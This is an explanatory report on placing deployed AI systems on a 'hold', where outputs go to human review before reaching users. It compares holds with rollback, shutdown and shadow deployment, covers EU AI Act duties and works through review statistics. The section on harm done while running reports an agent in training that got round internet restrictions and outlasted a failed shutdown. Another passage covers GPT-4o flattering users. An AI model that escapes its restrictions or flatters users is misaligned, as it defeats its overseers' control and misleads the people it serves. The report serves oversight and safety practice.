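# Holding a deployed AI system: sending its outputs to human review while keeping them from the people and programs that use them

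## What it means to hold a deployed AI system

Organisations use AI systems to summarise documents, score loan applications, answer customers and place orders, and people and other programs act on the outputs. Output quality can fall after an update or because the requests change. If it falls below the required standard, the organisation can switch the system off, roll it back to an earlier version that met the standard, or hold it. During a hold, the system keeps receiving real requests and producing outputs, but the outputs go to human reviewers, and only those a person approves reach the people and programs that normally use them.

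"Hold" is a convenient name for this state, not a standard industry term. Engineers, regulators and researchers use other names for parts of it, and some of those names also cover quite different arrangements, so the definition needs to be fairly exact.

### Five conditions

A deployed system is on hold when all of the following are true.

1. Real requests still arrive. A system that processes only old or invented cases is under test, and its results may not carry over to this week's requests.
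2. The system still computes outputs for those requests, so engineers can see whether a repair has worked.
3. No output reaches a downstream consumer without a person's approval. A downstream consumer is any person, program, database or other AI system that normally acts on the outputs.
4. People review the outputs. They work through a review queue, which is the list of outputs waiting for a human judgement, with rules for their order and deadlines. They need not get through all of it, since an output that nobody reviews simply stays back.
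5. Exit criteria exist. These are the conditions, written down in advance, under which the organisation lifts the hold. They refer to a bar, the measured standard that the system must meet to serve consumers, such as at most 2% of outputs with a serious error.

In this report, "deployed" has its everyday sense, meaning that people or programs have been acting on the system's outputs and lose something when the outputs stop. The software guide *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019) uses the word more narrowly. It reserves "deployment" for running a system in production without affecting customers, and "release" for running one that does affect them. By those definitions, a held system is still deployed but no longer released.

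Here, the outputs of an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, include every action it proposes, such as a trade or a change to a database.

### Other names for the practice

Official texts mostly name ways of taking a system out of use. The AI risk playbook from NIST, the US standards institute, lists superseding (bypassing), disengaging and deactivating a system, temporarily or for good. In the European Commission's text, *Article 20* of the EU AI Act requires a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The article does not mention holds, though a provider could plausibly present one as a step towards conformity.

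Practitioners come closer to describing a hold. *AI Kill Switch* (Leung, 2026) describes an "output override", in which the model keeps running while software intercepts its outputs. The software may then modify an output, flag it for human review or replace it with a rule-based decision, and only the version with human review resembles a hold. Leung also uses the phrase "automatic hold" once, without defining it, for the response to a sudden 40% drop in a model's approval rate. The article, which advertises a kit of compliance templates, shows how people in the field talk but offers little evidence about whether the method works.

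The nearest research design is in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), which gives each skill of an AI agent its own tier of autonomy. In the two drafting tiers, a person reviews or approves outputs before they take effect. In the top tier, the agent acts alone under monitoring. When the share of outputs that need human correction rises past a limit, the software automatically demotes the skill. The skill regains its tier only after the correction rate has fallen far enough and a person has recorded a new authorisation. A skill that drops from the top tier to a drafting tier is in effect on hold, although the paper has no special name for this state. Weber and Taneja have not tested demotion and return. Their pilot compared the quality of answers generated in different ways, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm.

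Two other designs contain the same idea. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent whose monitors find signs that outside text has corrupted its instructions. The agent can no longer execute trades by itself, but it still analyses securities and proposes orders under human control, with a $1,000 limit. *Assured autonomy* (2025) makes human authorisation the last step in a graded response. Controls narrow the system's allowed actions when it crosses a threshold, switch it to a conservative policy if the breaches persist, and require a person's authorisation before it commits to anything if the risk stays high.

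The word "hold" has a precedent in the mail server program Postfix, which keeps messages frozen in a "hold queue" until someone releases them. Postfix freezes single messages, whereas a hold on an AI system covers everything the system produces, more like a factory setting aside a whole suspect batch.

### An invented example

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to summarise 2,000 claims a day. A payment program and a service that writes letters to claimants both use the summaries. At most 2% of the summaries, or 40 a day, may contain serious errors. The previous version of the system made serious errors in 1.6%, or 32 a day. After an update, the rate rose to 6%, or 120 a day.

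The insurer has ten reviewers, and each can judge 60 summaries a day. Together they can judge 600 a day, which is 30% of the traffic.

### Two forms of hold

In a release-after-review hold, consumers receive an output only after a reviewer has approved or corrected it. The payment program still gets the held system's summaries, but later. The number of reviewers needed therefore grows with the number of outputs. The insurer would need 34 reviewers to check all 2,000 claims, but it has ten, who can check 600. The other 1,400 claims must wait or go to a fallback, which is whatever consumers receive in place of the held system's outputs, such as an earlier version's answer, a human's work, or a notice of delay.

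How well this kind of hold protects consumers depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that they mark as faulty. If corrections introduce no new errors, the error rate among released summaries is

6% × (1 − catch rate).

Reviewers must catch two thirds of the serious errors for the released summaries to meet the 2% bar, and about 73% for claimants to be as well off as they were with the previous version, which nobody had to check. An organisation can measure the catch rate by seeding the review queue with known errors, and Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind. In a release-after-review hold, somebody must also make sure that the seeded errors aren't released with the approved work.

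In a review-only hold, none of the held system's outputs reach consumers, who use only the fallback. Review serves only to measure the system and help repair it, so reviewers can work on a sample. The sample's size depends on how precisely the insurer needs to know the error rate, and hardly at all on the day's traffic. Ten reviewers are a reasonable number for this. Among 600 randomly chosen summaries, they should find about 36 serious errors if the rate is still 6%, and about 12 if it has returned to the 2% bar.

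In a review-only hold, no claim waits for a reviewer, and an error that a reviewer misses harms no claimant that day. Missed errors can still do harm later, because they make the held system look better than it is and may end the hold too soon. How well claimants are protected during the hold depends entirely on the fallback. If the previous version can return to service, claimants again face 32 serious errors a day. The insurer can then also run both versions on the same claims and have reviewers judge both summaries of each claim. In this paired comparison, differences between the claims cancel out. If the previous version cannot run, people have to write the summaries by hand or claimants have to wait, and a review-only hold quickly becomes expensive.

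The two forms can run at the same time. The insurer might release 600 reviewed summaries a day from the new version, for the claims where it is worth using, and use the previous version for the other 1,400.

### Neighbouring states

The table compares the two holds with the other states an organisation might keep a system in. "The system" means the version whose quality is in question.

| State | Do requests reach the system? | Does it produce outputs? | Who sees its outputs? | What do consumers get? |
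|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Yes | Yes | Consumers | The system's output, at once |
| Live service with sampled checks | Yes | Yes | Consumers; reviewers see a sample afterwards | The system's output, at once, and sometimes a later correction |
| Release-after-review hold | Yes | Yes | Reviewers, then consumers | An approved or corrected output after a wait; a fallback or a longer wait for the rest |
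| Review-only hold | Yes, often as copies | Yes | Reviewers only | The fallback |
| Shadow deployment | Yes, as copies | Yes | Engineers or evaluators who read the logs | The output of the version in service, or of the people who already do the work |
| Rollback | No, they go to the earlier version | No | Nobody | The earlier version's output |
| Shutdown | No | No | Nobody | A fallback or nothing |

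Checking a sample of outputs during live service can reveal errors but holds nothing back, so it isn't a mild form of hold, though organisations may be tempted to treat it as one. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has a tier in which the AI produces output and people check a sample afterwards. It advises teams without past data to start by sampling 20%. For the insurer that is 400 summaries a day, well within its reviewers' capacity. At the 6% error rate, those 400 would contain about 24 serious errors, which reviewers would find only after the payment program had received the summaries. About 96 more serious errors a day would be in summaries that nobody checked.

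Shadow deployment means running a version of a system on copies of live requests and logging its outputs without using them. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from a canary release, which serves a small fraction of real traffic with the new version. Shadow deployment is usually a step toward putting a new version into service. In the upgrade process for robots designed in *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), it comes before the new version takes over, and rollback comes after.

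A review-only hold that falls back to the previous version uses the same machinery as a rollback that leaves the withdrawn version running in shadow. The difference is that in a hold, people judge the withdrawn version's outputs against a written standard for its return. If the insurer only logs those outputs and nobody reviews them this way, it has done a rollback.

A shutdown can be temporary and may have conditions for ending it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital laboratories, recommends stop thresholds that can trigger a temporary suspension when safety is at risk. It also recommends revalidating the tool after some kinds of change before reactivating it. If the suspended tool stops reading slides, the laboratory has shut it down, and evidence for returning it to use has to come from stored cases or a separate trial.

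### Hard cases

A hospital's AI system might draft replies to patients' messages all day, with a clinician reviewing and editing each draft before sending it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and argue that for many applications it may remain the right one in the long term. It is not a hold, because nobody plans to end it and so nobody has written exit criteria. The clinician is also the system's downstream consumer, the person who normally acts on its drafts. If the drafts became unreliable, a hold would send them to a separate group of reviewers. Clinicians would then write their own replies in a review-only hold, or receive only the drafts that had passed review in a release-after-review hold.

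The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts out under review. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* guide describes three stages for automated workflows: producing only reports, proposing changes for maintainers to inspect in a "staged" mode, and making changes directly in production. A workflow in staged mode may look exactly like one on hold, but it has not yet been approved for live service. A held workflow was already in live service when it was withdrawn, so its consumers need something else to use in the meantime.

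History also distinguishes a hold from the shadow deployment of a new model that has never served anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports on an AI system that British hospitals first ran in "shadow mode", where radiologists and clinicians could not see its outputs and evaluators reviewed them afterwards. If the hospitals had also written down the requirements for going live, the system would have met all five conditions on the list. It still would not have been on hold, because no radiologist had been relying on it. Patient care went on as before, with no lost outputs to replace, so the hospitals could take as long as the evaluation needed, whereas the insurer's hold burdens claimants or staff every day.

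Medical researchers use many names for this kind of trial run. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as equivalents. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles, kept 75, and found wide variation in what researchers called the practice and why they did it. GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" differently, for a workflow that makes real changes to a safe target outside production. Anyone who searches for evidence about holds under these names therefore has to check what the system's outputs could affect in each case.

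A system that sends only its uncertain cases to people is harder to place. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out the usual rule. Each finished result comes with a signal *s*, for instance a confidence score. The organisation accepts the result without review if *s* is at or above a threshold τ, and sends it to a person if *s* is lower. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then a sum:

R(τ) = P(s ≥ τ and the result is right) + P(s < τ) × a(τ),

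where a(τ) is the probability that the human path resolves a case it receives. Results above the threshold go out unread, so this is live service for most of the traffic. Raising τ above every possible score makes the left-hand term vanish. Everything then goes to a person, reliability equals the human path's success rate, and the organisation has a release-after-review hold if it has also written exit criteria. A hold is thus the end stop of a dial that many organisations already have.

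The insurer could send only its 600 least certain summaries to the ten reviewers. To get back to the bar, it would need to remove at least 80 of the 120 daily errors, so even if the reviewers caught every error they saw, that 30% of the summaries would have to contain two thirds of all the errors. If the confidence score carried no information, the 600 would contain only about 36. The score may well carry some, but an update that damaged the summaries may have damaged the score too, and the insurer would have to check that before trusting it. If the insurer instead holds one class of claims fixed in advance, such as all those involving injury, no summary in that class gets through unread, so the hold is complete within it.

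A filter that blocks single outputs is not a hold either. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, count output filtering among the restrictions that an AI developer can impose short of shutdown, and think it especially suited to stopping dangerous biological or chemical designs. Such a filter works where software can recognise the bad output. It lets through everything it fails to recognise, and could easily miss a claims summary with a plausible but wrong amount. Often nobody reads what the filter blocks. An engineer could still build a hold from the same code by setting the filter to stop every output and send it to the review queue.

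## When to hold a system, and when to roll it back or switch it off

A hold takes more work to run than a rollback or a shutdown, because people have to read the outputs. The argument for doing that work has four premises.

1. The harm comes from people and programs acting on the outputs, and running the system does no harm by itself.
2. Downstream consumers can wait for a reviewer, or they have a fallback.
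3. Live requests carry information that stored test cases lack.
4. Reviewers can recognise the fault when they see it.

Each premise can fail, and the right response depends on which one does.

### Harm done while running

An AI agent can do damage halfway through a task, before there is any finished output to hold for review. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was still training, and that no customer was using, got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Sending the agent's finished work to reviewers would not have prevented the breach,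 because it happened while the agent was still working.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This was a shutdown, because no requests from the paused work reached the models and no outputs came back. In November the company described Control Room, a central system that halts the output of a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job asks for model output, the software checks the identifier and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request that depends on it. Refusing requests is also a way of shutting a model down, and it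 leaves no output for a reviewer to read.

A hold can still suit an agent if software intercepts every proposed action before it takes effect, but the organisation then has to trust the interception. A hold is a poor choice for an agent that has already found a way round its restrictions, and engineers should first stop the agent and close the route. OpenAI followed roughly this order after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

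### Consumers who cannot wait

Chatbot users expect replies in seconds, which no human review queue can deliver. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to roll the update back on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April. Requests went to the earlier version, so users stopped receiving the update's outputs.

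Rollback was the obvious choice because an earlier version was ready to serve. OpenAI could also have held the withdrawn update for review by running it on copies of new conversations, but reviewers would then have had to read users' private messages.

Rollback works only if the earlier version still performs well enough on current requests. It probably does if an update caused the fault, but it may do no better than the current version if the requests have changed. The people responsible therefore need to find out early whether the system or the requests changed. Sometimes no earlier version is available, for instance because the supplier has retired the old model.

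If the people and programs that use a system's outputs can't wait for review and have no fallback, the operator has to either shut the system down or leave it running below standard. Shutdown is usually right, but a translation tool that makes serious errors in 6% of sentences may still be better than nothing in an emergency room with no interpreter. The hospital could keep it running, warn the staff and check a sample of its output.

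### Whether a hold would teach anything

If an earlier version can serve the people and programs that use the system's outputs, rolling back to it protects them as well as a review-only hold does. The hold takes more resources, so it is worthwhile only if reviewers learn enough from live requests to justify them.

Reviewing a held system's outputs is likely to teach its operators something that earlier tests did not. Tests before deployment cover the failures that developers anticipated, under controlled conditions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that real use brings attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that such tests cannot anticipate. A system's performance can also differ between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis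 Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It measured how well the model's scores ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and varied a good deal between institutions, so the researchers advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients. A hospital that relied on a stored test set from elsewhere could easily misjudge its own error rate.

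Other faults can be worked on without live traffic. BBC News complained about inaccurate summaries from an Apple feature that condensed several phone notifications into one sentence. Apple switched the feature off only for the kinds of app where the fault mattered most. In January 2025 it disabled the feature for news apps and left it on for other types of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). A spokesperson told the BBC that the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" for news and entertainment apps, as quoted in T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended*. Notifications from those apps could still arrive, but without summaries.

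Holding Apple's summaries of news headlines would probably have added little. The headlines are public, so Apple's engineers could collect them each day, run the feature on them and check the summaries without reading anything on a customer's phone. When engineers can reproduce a fault this way, they can switch the system off and repair it offline.

Operators also learn nothing from review if the reviewers can't see the fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that human error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well their interventions work. The flattery in GPT-4o would have been hard for reviewers to catch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Users had approved individual replies that together made the assistant worse,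 and a reviewer judging one reply at a time might have approved them too.

Bias in a recruitment tool poses the same problem. Each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares rejection rates between groups. Gaube and colleagues assign such work to people who study aggregate results over days or weeks, rather than to those who correct single outputs in real time. Until an organisation has a measure that reveals the fault, rolling the system back or switching it off is safer than holding it, because reviewers would approve and release faulty outputs.

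### The case closest to a hold

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospitals paused alerts from an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported getting too many. The pause came between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes the pause.

Michigan's model probably kept scoring patients after its alerts stopped. Wong and colleagues analysed scores calculated up to 25 April at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. If Michigan's model ran to the end of that period, it still received patient data and produced scores, and only the alerts were missing. Michigan would then have had most of what a hold needs, but the study does not mention anyone reviewing the silenced alerts, or any written conditions for turning them back on.

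A full hold would have needed clinicians to check a sample of the silenced alerts against patients' records, in a month when hospitals had few clinicians to spare. Rollback looks less promising here than it was for GPT-4o, because the mix of patients had changed and an earlier version of the model would have been monitoring the same patients.

Michigan, Apple and OpenAI chose shutdown or rollback in these cases, sometimes for good reasons. None of them appears to have run a hold in the full sense, so the cases provide no evidence on how well a hold works.

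### What should trigger a hold

**A change in inputs or in the volume of outputs** is the easiest signal to watch, because nobody has to judge any outputs. Across the 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 1,363 three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. It had already reached 15% in the third week after the first case, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. A daily count might have given some warning before the nurses' complaints led to action.

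A count of alerts can't show that they were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. An unexplained jump in alerts should prompt an urgent check of actual outputs. The jump justifies a hold if the check finds errors, or if nobody can do the check quickly.

A single incident report can justify an immediate hold if the error was severe and could recur. Otherwise, it should lead to reviewing a larger sample of outputs. Reports matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out that hospital patients seldom know that an AI tool played a part in their care, so their reports may never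 mention it. Some health systems therefore send every safety report that might involve an AI tool to a specialist. An absence of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working.

Many organisations build on another company's model and may not hear about every update. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent software updates can alter a tool's risks. To detect unannounced changes, an organisation can record the model's version with each output and run the same stored requests every day. If the answers suddenly change, it has grounds to hold the system even before it knows whether they are worse, particularly if a fallback is ready.

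**Measured quality below the required standard.** Checking a sample of live outputs gives the most direct evidence that quality has fallen, but small samples are noisy. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example checks 100 of its 2,000 daily claims summaries, and reviewers catch every serious error in the sample. The insurer acts if they find five or more. While the true rate of serious errors is 1.6%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 44 days. If the rate jumps to 6%, the rule has a 72% chance of detecting the jump on the first day and 92% within two days.

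With a daily sample of 400 summaries and a limit of 15 errors, false alarms happen less than once a year, and the chance of detecting the jump on the first day rises to about 98%. Even this larger sample would miss a rise to 3% on nearly four days out of five. To notice a slow decline, the insurer also has to add up its samples over a week or more.

The Australian government's *Statement 36* tells agencies to automate rollback for critical failures that they have defined in advance, and to have people decide what to do about the rest. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 adds a deadline. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Without this rule, people who are unsure might let the system run until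 they finish investigating. The stopping mechanism needs testing as well. In the September breach, the model ran for two and a half hours after the flag.

### A false alarm against a late hold

A hold costs money every day whether or not the alarm was true, and it prevents harm only if the alarm was true. Let *p* be the probability that the system really has fallen below the bar, *B* the daily harm that the hold would then prevent, and *C* the daily cost of the hold. Holding is worthwhile when

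*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *B*.

The insurer's faulty update makes 88 more serious errors a day than the previous version did. If each one costs $500 to put right, the extra errors cost $44,000 a day. If the previous version serves as the fallback, the main cost of a review-only hold is ten reviewers at, say, $300 each a day, or $3,000. That is about 7% of $44,000, so the insurer should hold the update once it thinks there is a 7% chance that the alarm is true.

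Now suppose the previous version can't run, so all 2,000 claims have to wait, and a day's delay costs $15 per claim. The hold costs $33,000 on the first day, and the insurer should be about 75% sure before it acts. These figures are invented, but a ready fallback usually lets an organisation act on much weaker evidence.

If an earlier version is available, the insurer can roll back at the first serious suspicion, because a rollback without reviewers costs even less than the $3,000. It can then decide, with less time pressure, whether a review-only hold is worth paying for.

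Delaying a hold creates review work that continues after the hold begins. If the insurer acts three days late, the payment program has already used 6,000 summaries, about 360 of them with serious errors. Ten reviewers would need ten working days to find those errors, and during that time they could not review the held system's outputs.

Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. Frequent alarms take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may start to dismiss them. If a trigger produces mostly false alarms, the organisation should improve the check that follows an alarm before raising the trigger's threshold.

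### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. Summarising insurance claims may not count as high-risk, but recruitment does, so a bank that ranks job applicants with AI is a clearer example.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by safety law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The bank should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

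Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way for people to bring the system to a safe stop. A hold can't provide that stop, because a held system keeps running, so the bank needs a working stop control even if it always prefers to hold. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override an output, and a hold that releases outputs only after review lets them do so for every output.

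Article 20, on corrective action, leaves more room for a hold. A review-only hold affects applicants in nearly the same way as disabling the system, which is one of the remedies the article allows, and it gives engineers time to correct the system. A release-after-review hold is harder to defend, because if the system ranks people unfairly, the rankings that reviewers approve still come from a system that breaks the rules.

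The provider may also be unable to correct the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that build a recruitment system on someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company is responsible for the finished system's compliance but may lack the technical information it needs about the model. If it does, a hold could last for months with no prospect of repair, and the company should withdraw the system.

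Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the provider and the authorities. In a release-after-review hold, recruiters still use the rankings, so the bank has not suspended use. There is a stronger case that a review-only hold suspends use, since no ranking reaches a recruiter. But the system still processes applicants' data, and the article does not specify whether running it only for reviewers counts as use. The bank could ask the authority about this when it sends the required notice.

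A hold does not pause the deadlines for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. Sidhu and colleagues give the limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Act's definition covers only harm that has occurred, not near misses. The bank may therefore have to report the harm that led to the hold, but probably not the errors that reviewers catch before anyone acts on them.

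## Keeping live requests flowing and comparing old and new behaviour

Testing a repair only on stored cases can make a held system look better than it is. The hospital project *DEPLOYR* ran 12 models that make predictions about laboratory tests on live patient data, without letting the predictions influence care. The models generally scored several percentage points lower than they had on stored records. The researchers suggest that the data may have drifted, and that some items in the records warehouse were not available at the moment of a live prediction. No consumer is waiting for outputs during a review-only hold, so the organisation could save money by cutting off live requests, but its engineers would then discover such problems only after the hold had ended.

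Some faults appear only under live conditions. In experiments on robot upgrades, Qin and colleagues found that shadow deployment exposed 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying per experimental run, all of which isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests caught every case where an upgrade made a robot worse at recovering from failures, so not every repair needs live requests.

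Requests change as well. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version validated on an earlier workload may fail on the current one. Engineers can detect a change from the requests the fallback receives, but they have to run the held system to learn how well it handles the change.

Reviewers need the requests too. If nothing arrives for two weeks, managers will probably give the insurer's ten reviewers other work, leaving nobody to review the repaired version's outputs. Reviewers could practise on stored claims in the meantime, and those with known answers are good for training. After a few rounds, though, reviewers start to remember the answers, and they can't learn about a new kind of fraud or a new claim form from old claims. It is hard to say how much skill they would lose in two weeks, but the loss hardly matters for a hold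 of a few days.

Stored cases are still useful alongside live ones. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, tests every candidate version on the same frozen cases and keeps that measurement separate from the inspection of live conversations, which change with the traffic. The insurer also needs a frozen set, because if it tests Monday's repair only on Monday's claims and Thursday's only on Thursday's, one may score higher just because its claims were easier.

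### How the copying works

Suppose the insurer has put its updated version on a review-only hold and returned the previous version to service. Each new claim then goes through five steps.

1. A gateway, the software that receives requests first, copies the claim together with every document that the summary will draw on. If each version fetched the documents for itself, a claimant might upload a photograph in between, and the two versions would summarise different files.
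2. The gateway gives both copies the same identifier, so that software can match the outputs later.
3. It sends one copy to the previous version, whose summary goes to the payment program at once, and the other to the held version. Nothing waits for the held version, so a crash there delays no claimant.
4. The held version runs with its side effects disabled. It can read the policy database but not write to it, and if it tries to send a letter, it gets a dummy confirmation and no letter goes out.
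5. Software stores both summaries with the identifier, the exact version that wrote each one, and the time.

Commercial services already offer much of this. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes the design in Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models. SageMaker copies live requests to a "shadow variant" in real time and returns only the production version's responses to the application. The operator can log or discard the shadow responses. Discarding them is fine for a speed test, but a hold needs them logged so that reviewers can read them. SageMaker does not support shadow tests on some endpoints, including serverless and asynchronous ones, so an organisation should check its own set-up before it needs a hold.

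Large companies routinely copy live requests. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, shadow tests were part of more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning in 2025, and Uber planned to reach 100% in the second half of that year. Its platform makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak, so high volume alone doesn't prevent copying. The 75% may include uses where customers did see the new version's outputs, because Uber gives teams full credit for running their own experiments in place of a shadow test. Uber's automatic mode also looks mainly for shifts in the pattern of predictions, which software can detect without a human judge, so the figure is good evidence that copying works at scale but little evidence about human review.

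A repaired version can also harm the live service by overloading a database that both versions use. In *Ship to Production, Darkly*, Nugman (2022) explains how the anti-fraud team at the delivery company DoorDash limits this risk. The team first sends copies of about 1% of the traffic to a new model and checks for errors, missing data and unusual load. It then raises the share to 100%, still without letting the model make any decision. The insurer could bring each repaired version into the hold in the same way.

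The stored record has to show which version reviewers were judging. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording a fingerprint of each version, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, the measurements and any alerts. It also advises against letting a version modify itself during a trial, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests. In a hold, each repair should get a new version number, and the insurer should not pool results from before and after the repair.

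### Comparing two versions on the same claims

Because both summaries are on file, reviewers can compare the two versions on the same claims. The insurer picks 500 claims at random, and reviewers check both summaries of each claim for serious errors without knowing which version wrote which.

| | Previous version right | Previous version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Held version right** | 466 | 4 |
| **Held version wrong** | 26 | 4 |

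The held version made 26 + 4 = 30 serious errors, or 6.0%. The previous version made 4 + 4 = 8, or 1.6%.

The insurer can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the gap. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends it for comparing two systems that pass or fail on the same items. The test ignores the 470 claims on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because those claims don't favour either version. On the other 30, exactly one version was wrong. If the versions were equally reliable, we would expect each to be wrong on about 15 of these, but the held version was wrong on 26 and the other version on 4.

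The exact form of the test adds up the chances of a result at least this lopsided. There are 2³⁰ equally likely sequences of 30 coin tosses. The number of sequences with four heads or fewer is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 + 27,405 = 31,931.

Doubling this figure, to include results equally lopsided in the other direction, gives

*p* = 2 × 31,931 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00006.

Two equally reliable versions would produce a split this uneven about six times in 100,000.

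The size of the gap matters more to the insurer than the *p*-value. The estimated difference is (26 − 4) / 500, or 4.4 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically stray from one sample of claims to the next, is

√(26 + 4 − 22² / 500) / 500 ≈ 1.08 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 2.3 to 6.5 points. At 2,000 claims a day, the update therefore adds between 46 and 130 serious errors a day.

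If the insurer had judged each version on a different 500 claims, the interval would have been a little wider, at about 2.0 to 6.8 points. It would have needed about 620 claims per version to match the precision of the paired comparison. The saving is modest here because the two versions share only four errors. It grows when both versions get more of the same difficult claims wrong, because pairing removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Pairing also gives engineers a list of the 26 claims that the update got wrong and the previous version got right, which is a good place to start a repair.

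The comparison also helps to show whether the system or the requests changed. The previous version's error rate is 1.6%, the same as before the update, so the claims have probably not become harder. If both versions had done worse than expected, the insurer would suspect that the claims had become harder. Eight errors are too few to be sure, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 3.1%.

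Judging 1,000 summaries takes the ten reviewers less than two working days. Much smaller comparisons are of little use for finding faults this rare. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a design for reorganising teams of AI agents while they work, runs the new arrangement beside the old one for five tasks. A version that makes serious errors in 6% of its outputs would complete five tasks without a serious error 73% of the time.

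### Reading only the disagreements

Software could spare reviewers most of this work by comparing the two summaries first. Two summaries of the same claim rarely match word for word, so the software would have to extract facts such as the amount, the date and the type of injury, and pass on only the claims where these differ. If it did this reliably, reviewers would still see all 30 claims that only one version got wrong, so the estimated difference of 4.4 points and the result of McNemar's test would not change.

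The four claims that both versions got wrong might never reach a reviewer. If a scanned form is hard to read, both versions may misread the amount in the same way, and the software will find that they agree. The insurer would then calculate error rates of 5.2% and 0.8%, both too low.

This matters because the bar applies to all of the held version's errors, including those both versions make. Suppose that after a repair, the held version makes eight errors of its own and still makes the four shared ones. Its error rate in the sample is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%, which is above the 2% bar. Reviewers who read only the disagreements would find eight errors, or 1.6%, so the repair would seem to pass.

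Even if reviewers also read a random 100 of the 470 agreements, there would be a 38% chance that the sample contained none of the four shared errors. Reviewers can read the disagreements each day to check with little effort whether a repair has closed the gap with the previous version, but they need a random sample of all claims to decide whether to lift the hold.

### Telling chance and set-up apart from the version

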